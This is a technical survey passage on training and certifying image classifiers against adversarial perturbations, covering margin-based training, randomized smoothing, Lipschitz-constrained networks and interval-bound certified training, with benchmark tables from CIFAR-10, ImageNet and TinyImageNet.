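Xu and colleagues prove the formula for every norm from l1 to l-infinity. It also holds when $\hat x$ is only the nearest boundary point in its own neighbourhood, which is all that a search can be guaranteed to find in a deep network. It fails where the margin is not differentiable at $\hat x$, or where the nearest point jumps from one part of the boundary to another. For a misclassified input, the distance is zero and provides no gradient, so every method below needs another term for those inputs.

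### Three methods that train on the distance

Yan, Guo and Zhang (2018), in *Deep Defense*, didn't use this formula. They differentiated the search. DeepFool treats the boundary as straight, steps to where it should be, and repeats from there. Each step is

$$r = -\frac{m(x)}{\|\nabla m(x)\|^2}\,\nabla m(x)$$

which depends on the weights through ordinary network operations. Yan and colleagues build these steps into a larger network and backpropagate through all of them to differentiate the length of the total perturbation.

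The penalty for a correctly classified image is $e^{-c\rho}$, where $\rho$ is the length of the perturbation divided by the length of the image. With $c = 25$, the gradient of the penalty with respect to $\rho$ is about seven times as large at $\rho = 0.02$ as at $\rho = 0.1$, so training focuses on the less robust images. A linear penalty worked badly because a few very robust images dominated it. For misclassified images the penalty has the opposite sign, so training moves the decision boundary towards them.

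Fine-tuning a small CIFAR-10 network this way doubled the average DeepFool perturbation and raised clean accuracy from 79.7% to 81.7%. But the training objective itself used DeepFool. Under the Carlini–Wagner attack, which wasn't used in training, the average perturbation grew by a factor of 1.6. Accuracy under PGD rose from 21% to 45%, but the attack must have been mild, since the ordinary network kept 21% accuracy. The adversarially trained network in the comparison reached 27%, but Yan and colleagues trained it on a fixed set of adversarial images instead of generating new ones at every step.

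Ding and colleagues' max-margin adversarial (MMA) training needs only the end point of the search. For each correctly classified image, it runs PGD at the distance it last found for that image, then uses bisection along the resulting direction to find the decision boundary. If the distance to the boundary is below a threshold, the network trains on cross-entropy at the boundary point. Misclassified images get ordinary cross-entropy.

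MMA smooths the boundary by replacing the highest wrong-class score in the margin with a log-sum-exp, a smooth function that is never smaller than the maximum. On this soft boundary the correct class has a probability of exactly one half, so the cross-entropy there is log 2 wherever the boundary lies and can't be used to track training progress. Its gradient is still useful because it is parallel to the soft margin's gradient and half as long.

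However, MMA leaves out the division by the slope. If the slope at the boundary is 2 for one image and 8 for another, the true gradient gives the first image four times as much weight relative to the second as MMA does. Ding and colleagues also had to add the ordinary loss on clean images. Without it, the loss around each image became so flat that the boundary was hard to find with PGD.

In the original paper's tests on CIFAR-10, MMA left fewer training images close to an error than PGD training did, as intended. After MMA training, 20.4% of sampled training images were within an l2 distance of 0.05 from an error, compared with 37.8% after PGD training. With an l-infinity threshold of 32/255, MMA had 84.4% accuracy on clean images, 47.2% under attack at 8/255 and 18.9% at 16/255. PGD training at 8/255 had 85.1%, 46.5% and 12.3% respectively. TRADES did better than both under attack at 8/255,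 with 52.9%.

Xu and colleagues' method, DyART (dynamics-aware robust training), keeps the division by the slope. It also uses a soft boundary, which makes each search step cost one backward pass instead of one per class. It then minimises $e^{-\alpha d}/\alpha$ for images whose distance is below a threshold, so that closer images get more weight. They compared it with earlier methods on a Wide ResNet, using CIFAR-10 and AutoAttack:

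| Training | Clean accuracy | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 85.65% | 71.24% | 53.20% | 16.12% |
| TRADES | 82.92% | 70.68% | 54.28% | 21.59% |
| MMA | 83.22% | 64.42% | 44.02% | 13.78% |
| DyART | 85.55% | 71.73% | 54.69% | 20.79% |

MMA is nine points behind PGD training at 8/255 and no longer leads at 16/255. AutoAttack is a stronger test than the PGD attacks Ding and colleagues used, and the baselines benefit from better training recipes, including averaged weights and early stopping. DyART leads TRADES by only 0.4 points at 8/255, but its clean accuracy is 2.6 points higher.

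The priority DyART gives to images close to the decision boundary can't explain its advantage over MMA, although Xu and colleagues credit it with part of DyART's results. With their CIFAR-10 settings, $\alpha = 3$ and a threshold of 16/255, an image at the boundary gets only about 21% more weight than one at the threshold. In a second set of experiments with a different normalisation layer, setting $\alpha$ to zero, which weights all images below the threshold equally, gave 49.65% robust accuracy at 8/255. The best setting gave 50.03%, and MMA gave 38.61%. The correct gradient, the lower threshold and the different search could each explain the advantage, but no experiment separates their effects.

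All three methods share a weakness with adversarial training. Any boundary point that a search finds is at least as far away as the nearest one, so they maximise an upper bound on the distance. With the 20 search steps that DyART uses, Xu and colleagues found that hardly any l-infinity boundary points met all three of their conditions for being even locally nearest, and they check only two of these during training. Maximising a lower bound would be safer, because the true distance is always at least as large as the bound.

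### A lower bound from a vote

Randomised smoothing provides such a bound by changing the classifier. Instead of classifying an image once, it adds Gaussian noise to many copies, classifies each copy, and returns the class with the most votes. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that if the winning class has a vote share $p$ above one half, no perturbation with an l2 size below

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

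can change the outcome of the vote. Here $\sigma$ is again the standard deviation of the noise, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of $\Phi$. In the linear example, the vote share of 97.7% under noise of 0.25 gives a certified radius of 0.25 × 2 = 0.5, the exact distance to the boundary.

Among all classifiers with a vote share of 97.7%, a linear one loses votes fastest when an adversary moves the input. A shift of 0.25 lowers its share to $\Phi(1)$, or 84.1%, and a shift of 0.5 lowers it to one half. A deep network with the same initial share can't lose votes faster, so the theorem applies whatever the network's layers are. The guarantee covers only the vote, though, and an adversary may still fool the underlying network with a much smaller change.

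The proof turns probabilistic robustness into a worst-case guarantee, but certification requires establishing the vote share with high confidence. Even if 100,000 noisy copies all agree, one can be 99.9% confident only that the share exceeds 99.993%, which limits the radius to about 3.8σ. *RRISE* (Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cohen and colleagues used up to 100,000 copies per ImageNet image, which took about 110 seconds on one graphics card. At that rate, certifying all 50,000 validation images would take more than 1,500 GPU-hours.

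### Making the vote differentiable

Cohen and colleagues trained the underlying network with plain noise augmentation. Later in 2019, Salman and colleagues applied adversarial training to the smoothed classifier. Their method, SmoothAdv, searches for a perturbation that raises the loss of the network's average output over noisy copies of the input. Each search step processes all those copies, which makes training slow.

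*MACER* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2020) puts the certified radius directly into the loss and trains without an attack. A sampled vote share is a count, so it has no useful gradient. *MACER* therefore replaces each vote with softmax probabilities, computed after multiplying the network's scores by a factor $\beta$, and averages these over the noisy copies. The paper proves that the radius formula still holds for the classifier that picks the class with the highest average, so the soft vote has its own valid certificate. As $\beta$ grows, the soft vote approaches the hard one.

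The factor $\beta$ matters because scaling the weights changes the soft vote. With $\beta = 1$, the linear model has an average probability of 84.4% for the correct class and a soft radius of 0.25, half the true distance of 0.5. Doubling the weights raises the soft radius to 0.37 without moving the boundary. At $\beta = 16$, the value Zhai and colleagues use, the soft radius is 0.497, so greater confidence can barely increase it.

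There is also a numerical problem. The derivative of $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is 2.5 at a share of one half, 18.5 at 97.7% and about 2,500 at 99.99%. MACER therefore stops rewarding an image once its radius $R$ reaches a threshold $R_0$. For a correctly classified image, the loss is

$$-\log \bar p_y + \lambda \max(0,\ R_0 - R)$$

where $\bar p_y$ is the average probability of the correct class and $\lambda$ sets the weight of robustness. Misclassified images contribute only the first term. Zhai and colleagues set $R_0$ to 4σ, which happens to be just above the largest radius that 100,000 votes can certify.

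They compared the three training methods on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-110 and noise of 0.25. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier gets right with a certified radius of at least the stated size:

| Training | Radius 0 | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 0.75 | Average radius | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise augmentation | 75% | 60% | 43% | 26% | 0.416 | 1.3 hours |
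| SmoothAdv | 74% | 67% | 57% | 47% | 0.538 | 82.9 hours |
| MACER | 81% | 71% | 59% | 43% | 0.556 | 61.6 hours |

MACER processes 16 noisy copies of each image, and an epoch takes 16 times as long as with noise augmentation. It is still about four times faster per epoch than SmoothAdv, but the table doesn't fully show this difference because MACER trained for 440 epochs and SmoothAdv for 150. Zhai and colleagues report that MACER already performs comparably to SmoothAdv after 150 epochs. On ImageNet, MACER took 118 hours to train and reached 57% certified accuracy at radius 0.5, while SmoothAdv took 193 hours and reached 56%.

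SmoothAdv remains better at large radii. With noise of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, it certified 29% of images at radius 1.5, compared with 19% for MACER, even though MACER had the higher average radius. The better method therefore depends on which radius matters, and the average radius has its own problems as a metric.

### Smoothing after MACER

Smoothing lowers clean accuracy because the network has to classify noisy images. Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2022), in *Robust and Accurate*, trained a ResNet-50 to give similar outputs for different noisy copies of the same image. With noise of 0.5, it had a certified accuracy of 42.2% on ImageNet at radius 1, close to MACER's 43%, but its clean accuracy was only 57.2%. A larger network without smoothing reached 83.4%. They built a hybrid that uses the smoothed network only for images it is confident about, and the unsmoothed one for the rest. The hybrid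 had a clean accuracy of 80.0% and a certified accuracy of 28.2% at radius 1. The choice between the networks also needs a certificate for the guarantee to be valid.

Another approach is to remove the noise before classifying. Diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, can do this for an existing classifier. But the denoiser makes mistakes, so *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) trains the classifier adversarially on the hardest ones. MACER trains without attacks, whereas this method uses them to target the denoiser's mistakes. On MNIST it raised certified accuracy at radius 1.25 from 89.8% to 92.0%.

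Using a single noise level for all images is as crude as using a single radius, because an image far from the boundary could tolerate more noise and have a larger certified radius. Kung and Chen (2024), in *Towards Large Certified Radius in Randomized Smoothing using Quasiconcave Optimization*, found that for up to 98% of CIFAR-10 images and more than 90% of ImageNet images, the certified radius rises to a single peak and then falls as the noise increases, so a binary search finds the best level quickly. But the certification theorem assumes the same noise at every point around the image. If an attacked image leads the search to a different level, the original image's certificate no longer covers the attacked one. Horváth and colleagues warn that choosing the noise per image often sacrifices statistical soundness. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) trains a separate estimator to set the noise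 level, which took 2.5 GPU-hours on CIFAR-10 and about 500 on ImageNet.

Recent work also tries to reduce the computation needed for certification. Park and colleagues train a second network to predict the vote shares from the clean image in one pass, then subtract a safety correction calibrated on held-out images. The resulting certified accuracy is within 0.84 percentage points of that from sampling, and the computation saved exceeds the extra training after about 100,000 images. But the guarantee holds, with a given probability, only for images drawn from the same distribution as the calibration set, which excludes images altered by an adversary.

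*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces sampling with a calculation on a linear approximation of the network, which makes certification nearly ten times faster. It reports 76.1% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an l1 radius of 3, where the best earlier method in its comparison had 29.2%. Such a large gain calls for caution because a linear approximation can overstate the vote share. The computed radius is a guarantee only if the calculation also bounds that error.

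### Networks with a known Lipschitz constant

A certificate needs neither a search nor a vote if the network's design limits how fast its scores can change. A function has Lipschitz constant $L$ if moving the input by one unit never changes the output by more than $L$. In the linear example, the margin has a constant of 4, and dividing the margin by it gives the distance of 0.5 again. For a network whose list of scores has an l2 constant of $L$, the difference between two scores changes by at most $\sqrt2\,L$ per unit, and *Lipschitz Thinking* gives the certified radius as

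$$R = \frac{m(x)}{\sqrt2\,L}$$

One forward pass computes the margin, and standard backpropagation differentiates it. If the design also fixes $L$ at 1, the certified radius is the margin divided by $\sqrt2$, and scaling up the network's weights can't enlarge it.

Every standard feed-forward network has a Lipschitz constant, but it is hard to compute. An easy upper bound is the product of the layers' constants, where a linear layer's constant is its largest singular value, the largest factor by which it can stretch any input. This bound is usually far too large. Suppose one layer keeps the first of two values and shrinks the second to a tenth, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has a constant of 1, so the bound is 1, but together they shrink every input to a tenth of its length. In a deep network these errors multiply, and the certificate becomes useless.

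Orthogonal layers avoid this problem. They rotate or reflect their input without changing its length, so no layer loosens the bound by shrinking distances. Ordinary gradient steps would not keep the matrices orthogonal, so earlier methods computed each matrix from unconstrained parameters, for example with a matrix exponential, which is slow. Most Lipschitz networks stayed below 32 million parameters, and making them larger soon stopped helping.

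*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) updates the orthogonal matrices directly. Each training step multiplies a matrix by a rotation small enough to approximate well with the first few terms of a power series, which takes at most five extra matrix multiplications. Tiny errors build up, so once per epoch the method replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one.

Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution acting on a single channel preserves length only if its kernel has exactly one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution can only shift the image and possibly flip its sign. They therefore drop convolutions, shift some channels by one position in each direction, and use the orthogonal matrices to mix the results.

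With these changes they trained networks of one to two billion parameters, and accuracy kept improving with size. On ImageNet, LipNeXt raised certified accuracy at radius 1 by up to 8% over earlier Lipschitz networks. It also set records for clean and certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. For researchers who prefer convolutions, the library *Orthogonium* (2025) offers orthogonal ones that run only about 10% slower than ordinary convolutions at ImageNet scale.

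These certificates, like those from Gaussian smoothing, cover l2 perturbations and guarantee little against the l-infinity attacks used in most adversarial training experiments. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, an l2 radius of 1 guarantees safety only against l-infinity changes of up to about 0.66/255, while the usual ImageNet test allows changes of up to 4/255.

The other limit is how well such networks fit the data. Hu and colleagues note that earlier ones often underfitted even CIFAR-100. In principle, a function with a Lipschitz constant of 1 can represent any decision boundary. For two classes, the distance to the boundary, with a minus sign on one side, is such a function, and using it as the score would make the certificate exact. *Lipschitz Thinking* describes networks designed to approximate this function. Their score must change at a rate of exactly 1 near the boundary,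 and wherever it changes more slowly, the certificate underestimates the distance.

Layers that come close to this ideal are hard to build and train. ReLU has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but it sets negative inputs to zero and so loses some of the length that the orthogonal layers preserved. LipNeXt uses a variant of the absolute value instead. Attention, the core operation of transformers, has no simple Lipschitz bound, so LipNeXt omits it but uses other parts of transformer design. The constraint also applies everywhere, including far from any real image, where robustness has no practical value.

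## Why can a tighter robustness guarantee make a worse training objective?

Certified training bounds a network's scores only over each training input's perturbation set, so it doesn't need a Lipschitz constraint that holds everywhere. It passes bounds on the input through the layers to get bounds on the scores, then minimises the loss at the worst scores those bounds allow. The true worst-case loss is at least the loss an attack finds and at most this certified loss.

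In practice, the loosest bound in common use often trains the best networks, even though a tighter bound is closer to the worst-case loss and so should make a better objective. All the experiments below use l-infinity perturbations and, with one exception at the end, ReLU networks.

### Passing intervals through a network

The loosest method is interval bound propagation (IBP), which keeps a lower and an upper limit for every value in the network. Suppose two inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ can each lie anywhere between −1 and 1, and feed two hidden neurons:

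$$a = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2), \qquad b = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$$

Let the margin be $3.5 - a - b$. Both $x_1+x_2$ and $x_1-x_2$ lie between −2 and 2, so after the ReLU the neurons $a$ and $b$ each lie between 0 and 2. Their sum is at most 4, so the margin is at least −0.5. Because this bound is negative, IBP can't rule out an error. The certified loss is the logistic loss at a margin of −0.5, which is 0.974.

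In fact, no error is possible. The sum $a+b$ never exceeds 2, so the worst margin is 1.5 and the worst-case loss is 0.201. IBP overestimates the sum because it treats the neurons as independent, but $a$ can reach 2 only when $x_2 = 1$, and $b$ only when $x_2 = -1$.

For a linear layer with weights $W$ and offsets $v$, IBP turns intervals with centres $c$ and half-widths $h$ into intervals with

$$\text{centres } Wc+v, \qquad \text{half-widths } |W|\,h$$

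and a ReLU simply acts on both ends of each interval. These are ordinary network operations, so backpropagation can differentiate the final bound without any search. For a single linear layer the bound is exact, and matches the earlier formula for an l-infinity adversary. The error comes from stacking layers, and it can grow exponentially with depth.

Because IBP uses the absolute values of the weights, the half-width for $x_1+x_2$ would be 2 whatever the signs of the two weights. Training therefore narrows the intervals mainly by shrinking weights or by making neurons inactive over the whole perturbation set. These changes make a network easy to certify but less accurate. At the full radius, the intervals of an untrained network are too wide to be useful, so training usually starts with a radius of zero and raises it over many epochs.

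### Bounds made of straight lines

IBP is the simplest relaxation, meaning a set that contains every output the network can produce. Tighter relaxations bound each neuron by linear functions of the previous layer, and trace those functions back to the input before substituting numbers. They treat linear layers and ReLUs whose input can't change sign exactly, and approximate only the unstable neurons, whose input may be positive or negative.

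For an unstable neuron with input $z$ between −2 and 2, the upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, which gives $\tfrac12 z+1$. Applied to both neurons in the example, this yields

$$a+b \le \tfrac12(x_1+x_2)+1+\tfrac12(x_1-x_2)+1 = x_1+2 \le 3$$

Here $x_2$ cancels, as it should. The margin is now at least 0.5, which proves that the prediction is safe, and the certified loss falls to 0.474.

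The relaxations DeepZ and CROWN share this upper line but use different lower lines. DeepZ uses a parallel line, $\tfrac12 z$. CROWN, which is mathematically identical to DeepPoly, uses either 0 or $z$, whichever leaves less area between the two lines. hBox and CROWN-IBP are compromises. hBox treats linear layers exactly but uses plain intervals for unstable neurons, while CROWN-IBP uses IBP for the hidden layers and CROWN's lines for the final scores.

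DeepZ usually gives tighter bounds than IBP, but not always. The two neurons come from a toy network in *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2021), where DeepZ gives $a+b$ a lower bound of −1 and IBP gives the exact lower bound, 0.

### The paradox of certified training

Jovanović and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on MNIST with each relaxation at a radius of 0.3, for pixel values between 0 and 1. They then counted the test images that the same relaxation could certify. To measure tightness, they took an ordinarily trained network, plotted the share of images each relaxation certified against the radius, and computed the area under the curve:

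| Relaxation | Tightness on an ordinary network | Certified after training with it |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8% |

Chance is an unlikely explanation. Over ten random seeds, IBP averaged 86.1% with a standard deviation of 0.56 points.

The result is a paradox because the tighter relaxation would do at least as well if training found the best possible weights. Suppose one relaxation is tighter than another on every network. With the weights that let the looser one certify the most images, the tighter one certifies at least as many, and its own best weights can do no worse. Jovanović and colleagues state this as a theorem. It applies to hBox and IBP because hBox is provably tighter, so the three points that hBox loses must come from the optimisation.

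The theorem doesn't cover the other rows, because no strict order holds between those relaxations and IBP, and which one is tighter can change after training. On the IBP-trained network, IBP certified 86.8% of images, while CROWN, DeepZ and CROWN-IBP each certified at most 64.9%. On the networks trained with CROWN or DeepZ, IBP certified less than 1%. Each network had adapted to the bound used in training, so a relaxation's tightness on an ordinary network is a poor predictor of its tightness on a network trained with it.

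The paradox also depends on the radius. At a radius of 0.1 instead of 0.3, DeepZ certified 94.9% and IBP 94.6% on the same architecture. On a fully connected network at the same radius, DeepZ certified 92.5% and IBP 89.5%.

### Jumps and sensitivity to the weights

Jovanović and colleagues blame two properties of the tighter losses. One is that some of them are discontinuous, meaning that they jump when a weight changes very slightly. Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, give an example with one neuron:

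$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x+w)+1, \qquad -1\le x\le 1$$

The neuron's input runs from $w-1$ to $w+1$. When $w$ is between −1 and 0, most of this interval is negative, so DeepPoly uses 0 as the lower line and the lower bound on $y$ is 1. When $w$ is above zero, most of the interval is positive, so DeepPoly uses the line $x+w$ instead. The lowest value of that line is $w-1$, which makes the lower bound on $y$ equal to $w$. The bound therefore drops from 1 to 0 as $w$ passes zero.

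The neuron's true minimum is 1 for every $w$ up to 1, so it doesn't change at that point, and IBP computes it exactly. DeepPoly chooses its line to minimise an area, which doesn't necessarily give the best bound on the final output.

If $y$ is a margin, certified training is meant to raise this bound. At $w=-0.01$ the bound is 1 and its slope is zero, so the gradient doesn't show that increasing $w$ by 0.02 would cut the bound to 0.01. An update that reduces the loss on another image could cause such an increase. The slope is positive at the new point, so gradient descent then increases $w$ further, away from the jump.

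The other property is sensitivity, which describes how complicated the bound is as a function of the weights. If we shift all the first-layer weights along a fixed direction, IBP's bounds change piecewise linearly. In DeepZ and CROWN, the slope of the upper line is $u/(u-l)$, where $l$ and $u$ are the limits on the neuron's input. These limits depend on the weights, so every unstable layer adds more fractions. The bound becomes a ratio of polynomials whose degree, in the worst case, is

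$$2\cdot 3^B M^{B+1}$$

for layers of $M$ neurons and $B$ further pairs of ReLU and linear layers after the first two linear layers. With four linear layers of ten neurons each, $B$ is 2 and the degree can reach 18,000. Such a function can have many local optima where gradient descent gets stuck.

IBP is continuous and insensitive. hBox is discontinuous, DeepZ is sensitive, and CROWN and CROWN-IBP are both discontinuous and sensitive. These properties explain IBP's lead but not the order of the other methods, since CROWN-IBP has both faults and still beats DeepZ by more than five points.

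Jovanović and colleagues tested the effect of jumps more directly. They loosened IBP by widening each interval before every ReLU by up to 1, and varied how often the amount of widening jumped as the interval's ends moved. Looseness stayed comparable, but certified accuracy fell from 81.8% with the fewest jumps to 57.0% with the most. A version without jumps that always widened by the full amount reached 80.0%, so a tighter loss with a few jumps can still beat a looser continuous one. They also tried to repair the existing relaxations, but removing one fault usually introduced another, and no repaired version beat IBP.

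### Smoothing the loss over the weights

Balauca and colleagues leave the relaxation alone and smooth the loss that it produces. They replace the certified loss $L$ at weights $\theta$ with its average over nearby weights:

$$L_\sigma(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)}\big[L(\theta+\varepsilon)\big]$$

Unlike randomised smoothing, this method adds noise to the weights rather than the inputs, and only during training. The smoothed loss is provably infinitely differentiable as long as $L$ grows more slowly than roughly $e^{|\theta|^2}$. If the weights are bounded, its slope is bounded too. The theorem also includes the claim that local minima become shallower, but the proof of that part leaves out the loss outside the minimum's own valley, a simplification that is reasonable only for small $\sigma$.

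In the one-neuron example with $\sigma = 0.1$, the smoothed bound at $w=0$ is 0.54 and its slope is −3.5. Raising $w$ therefore lowers the bound, which the gradient did not indicate before smoothing.

The noise scale has to be chosen carefully, because too little noise leaves bad local minima in place and too much distorts the loss. In a one-dimensional illustration, $\sigma=0.25$ left a bad local minimum, 0.5 removed it, and 1.0 moved the global minimum to the wrong place. On a small convolutional network, plots of the DeepPoly loss along one direction showed a bad minimum at $10^{-6}$ that was gone at $5\times10^{-5}$, and at $5\times10^{-4}$ the loss was almost flat. In training, however, one of the two algorithms worked well with scales between $10^{-3}$ and $10^{-2}$, which are larger than the scale that nearly flattened the loss in the plots.

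That algorithm, PGPE (policy gradients with parameter-based exploration), never differentiates the loss. It draws a random change $\varepsilon$ to the weights, computes the loss at $\theta+\varepsilon$ and $\theta-\varepsilon$, multiplies the difference by $\varepsilon$, and averages the result over many draws. In the example, a draw of 0.05 gives bounds of 0.05 and 1, so PGPE's estimate reflects the drop. PGPE also works with bounds that have no usable derivative.

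However, PGPE is slow. Each step uses 256 loss evaluations to explore only 128 directions, while even the small MNIST network has 5,200 weights. Training that network took about 300 GPU-hours, and some runs lasted more than a week on eight GPUs.

Randomised gradient smoothing (RGS) averages the ordinary gradients at a few noisy weight settings. Two settings per step were enough, which roughly doubles the training computation and makes RGS up to 40 times faster than PGPE. But averaging slopes misses the jumps in the loss, just as differentiating a count misses changes in the prediction. At $w=0$ in the example, half the draws have slope 0 and half have slope 1, so RGS gives a slope of 0.5 instead of the correct −3.5. Balauca and colleagues acknowledge that RGS doesn't recover the smoothed gradient of a discontinuous loss.

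It worked anyway. They trained the small network on MNIST at a radius of 0.1 and certified every version with the same complete verifier, the kind that splits the problem into cases:

| Relaxation | Ordinary gradients | PGPE | RGS |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 91.23% | 87.02% | 90.46% |
| CROWN-IBP | 88.76% | 90.23% | 90.71% |
| DeepPoly | 90.04% | 91.53% | 91.88% |

The loosest relaxation performed best with ordinary gradients, while the tightest performed best with either kind of smoothing. Weight noise made IBP worse, so the improvement isn't just a general benefit of adding noise during training. But RGS doesn't account for the jumps, so its gain probably comes from escaping poor local optima, or from something else that the theorem doesn't describe.

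On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, a five-layer network trained with DeepPoly and RGS reached 54.91% certified accuracy, compared with 45.36% for IBP and 53.81% for MTL-IBP, a leading method that mixes IBP with adversarial training. Training with DeepPoly and RGS took about 350 GPU-hours (160 epochs at 2.2 GPU-hours each), while IBP took one hour and MTL-IBP just over three. DeepPoly required too much compute for the seven-layer network that most researchers use, on which MTL-IBP reaches a much higher certified accuracy than any of these results.

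Smoothing didn't remove the paradox at large radii. On the five-layer network at 8/255, DeepPoly with RGS certified 25.25% of CIFAR-10 images, while IBP certified 29.12%. Starting from the IBP-trained weights raised DeepPoly's figure to 29.25%, only 0.13 percentage points above IBP alone. Balauca and colleagues suspect that large perturbations make so many neurons unstable that certification requires the strong constraint IBP places on the network, even though its bounds are loose.

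### Mixing an upper bound with a lower bound

The most successful methods keep IBP but weaken its influence by combining it with the loss that a PGD attack finds. MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of the two losses:

$$(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{attack}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{IBP}}$$

CC-IBP, a closely related method, averages the score differences before applying the loss. In the two-neuron example, the attack finds a margin of 1.5 and IBP gives −0.5. With $\alpha = 0.1$, MTL-IBP's loss is 0.279, while CC-IBP's averaged margin of 1.3 gives a loss of 0.241.

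*Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023) proves that CC-IBP, MTL-IBP and some similar losses are expressive. A loss is expressive if it rises continuously from the attack loss to the certified loss as a single adjustable parameter, $\alpha$, goes from 0 to 1.

SABR gets a similar effect by shrinking the box. It uses PGD to find a bad perturbation, then runs IBP on a small box around it, shifted if necessary to stay inside the perturbation set. In the example, PGD might find $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 0$. A box with a half-width of 0.2 covers $x_1$ from 0.6 to 1 and $x_2$ from −0.2 to 0.2. Each neuron is at most 1.2 in that box, so the margin is at least 1.1. This is much closer to the true worst case of 1.5 than IBP's bound of −0.5 on the full box.

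None of these mixtures is guaranteed to be an upper bound on the worst-case loss. This doesn't weaken the final certificate, because a complete verifier checks the finished network separately. The loss only has to produce a network that is accurate and feasible to verify. Verification takes more computation as the number of unstable neurons grows, and certified training leaves fewer of them than adversarial training does.

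### A controlled comparison

Published results for these methods are hard to compare, because researchers used different verifiers, time limits and amounts of tuning. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024), in *CTBENCH*, put the main methods into one code library, tuned each of them, and trained the same seven-layer network:

| Training | CIFAR-10, 2/255: clean | Certified | CIFAR-10, 8/255: clean | Certified | TinyImageNet, 1/255: clean | Certified |
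|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 88.67% | about 0% | 78.71% | about 0% | 46.78% | about 0% |
| IBP | 67.49% | 55.99% | 48.51% | 35.28% | 26.77% | 19.82% |
| CROWN-IBP | 67.60% | 57.11% | 48.25% | 32.59% | 28.44% | 22.14% |
| SABR | 77.86% | 63.61% | 52.71% | 35.34% | 30.58% | 20.96% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 64.41% | 54.28% | 35.41% | 35.97% | 27.73% |

The zeros for PGD mean the verifier failed to certify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. The network may well be robust on many of them, since it had 72.41% accuracy under attack at 2/255.

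Mixing in the attack loss adds 8.4 points of certified accuracy over IBP at 2/255, but only 0.13 at 8/255. Mao and colleagues also estimated how close IBP's intervals were to the tightest possible ones on each trained network. At small radii, the networks with the loosest IBP intervals had the highest certified accuracy. These networks had kept more flexibility, and the verifier could compensate for the loose intervals after training. This pattern was not clear at large radii.

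CROWN-IBP also beats IBP at the two smaller radii and loses to it at 8/255. In this comparison, CROWN-IBP starts training with the tighter bound and gradually replaces it with IBP's, which avoids some of the trouble it had in the earlier MNIST experiment.

### The newest results

Even CTBench left some methods undertuned. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) ran an automated search over 300 configurations per benchmark to find each method's best combinations of clean and certified accuracy. CROWN-IBP improved most on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, from 67.60% to 76.33% clean accuracy and from 57.11% to 60.94% certified accuracy. This was partly because the search restored a gradual shift from the clean loss to the certified loss, which researchers had dropped as unnecessary. The configurations it found also tended to keep more of the tighter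 bound at 2/255 and almost none of it at 8/255.

Two other methods from 2026 learn from a teacher, an adversarially trained network with the same architecture. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) introduces CC-Dist, which adds a term to CC-IBP that pulls the network's last hidden layer towards the teacher's. CC-Dist bounds this term as it does the main loss, by mixing the values under attack with IBP's limits.

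*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) introduces a simpler method, AD-CERT, which replaces the attack loss in MTL-IBP with the KL divergence between the teacher's output on the clean image and the network's output on the attacked one. With ordinary labels, larger score differences can keep lowering the attack loss, but the teacher's probabilities set a finite target. If the teacher gives the correct class a probability of 0.8 and another class 0.1, the ideal difference between their scores is log 8, or about 2.1, and exceeding it raises the loss.

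The table gives the retuned configurations that Kaulen and colleagues set against CTBench's results, followed by the two methods with teachers:

| Training | CIFAR-10, 2/255: clean | Certified | CIFAR-10, 8/255: clean | Certified | TinyImageNet, 1/255: clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP, retuned | 69.18% | 55.99% | 50.98% | 35.35% | 32.12% | 21.60% |
| CROWN-IBP, retuned | 76.33% | 60.94% | 52.47% | 34.41% | 30.82% | 22.20% |
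| SABR, retuned | 80.15% | 64.44% | 56.06% | 34.26% | 42.10% | 27.42% |
| MTL-IBP, retuned | 79.87% | 64.54% | 54.18% | 35.27% | 39.75% | 30.67% |
| CC-Dist | 81.55% | 64.60% | 55.13% | 35.52% | 43.78% | 27.88% |
| AD-CERT | 79.21% | 65.08% | 53.69% | 35.84% | 40.06% | 28.19% |

At 2/255, the last four methods are within 0.7 points of each other in certified accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues treat differences below 0.5 points as noise, so there is no clear winner. On TinyImageNet, AD-CERT had the best certified accuracy in its own comparison, but MTL-IBP, an older loss, beats it by 2.5 points after retuning, with almost the same clean accuracy.

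The absolute figures are probably too high, because Kaulen and colleagues followed the field's usual practice of choosing settings on the test images. When they chose settings on held-out training images instead, the results on CIFAR-10 were almost always worse.

At 8/255, results have hardly improved since plain IBP, which certifies 35.35% of images when well tuned, only half a point less than AD-CERT. In the comparison by Melis and colleagues, only SortNet does much better. It is a network without ReLUs whose design fixes its Lipschitz constant at 1. It certifies 40.39% at 8/255 with a clean accuracy of 54.84%, but only 56.94% at 2/255, about eight points less than the best ReLU networks.

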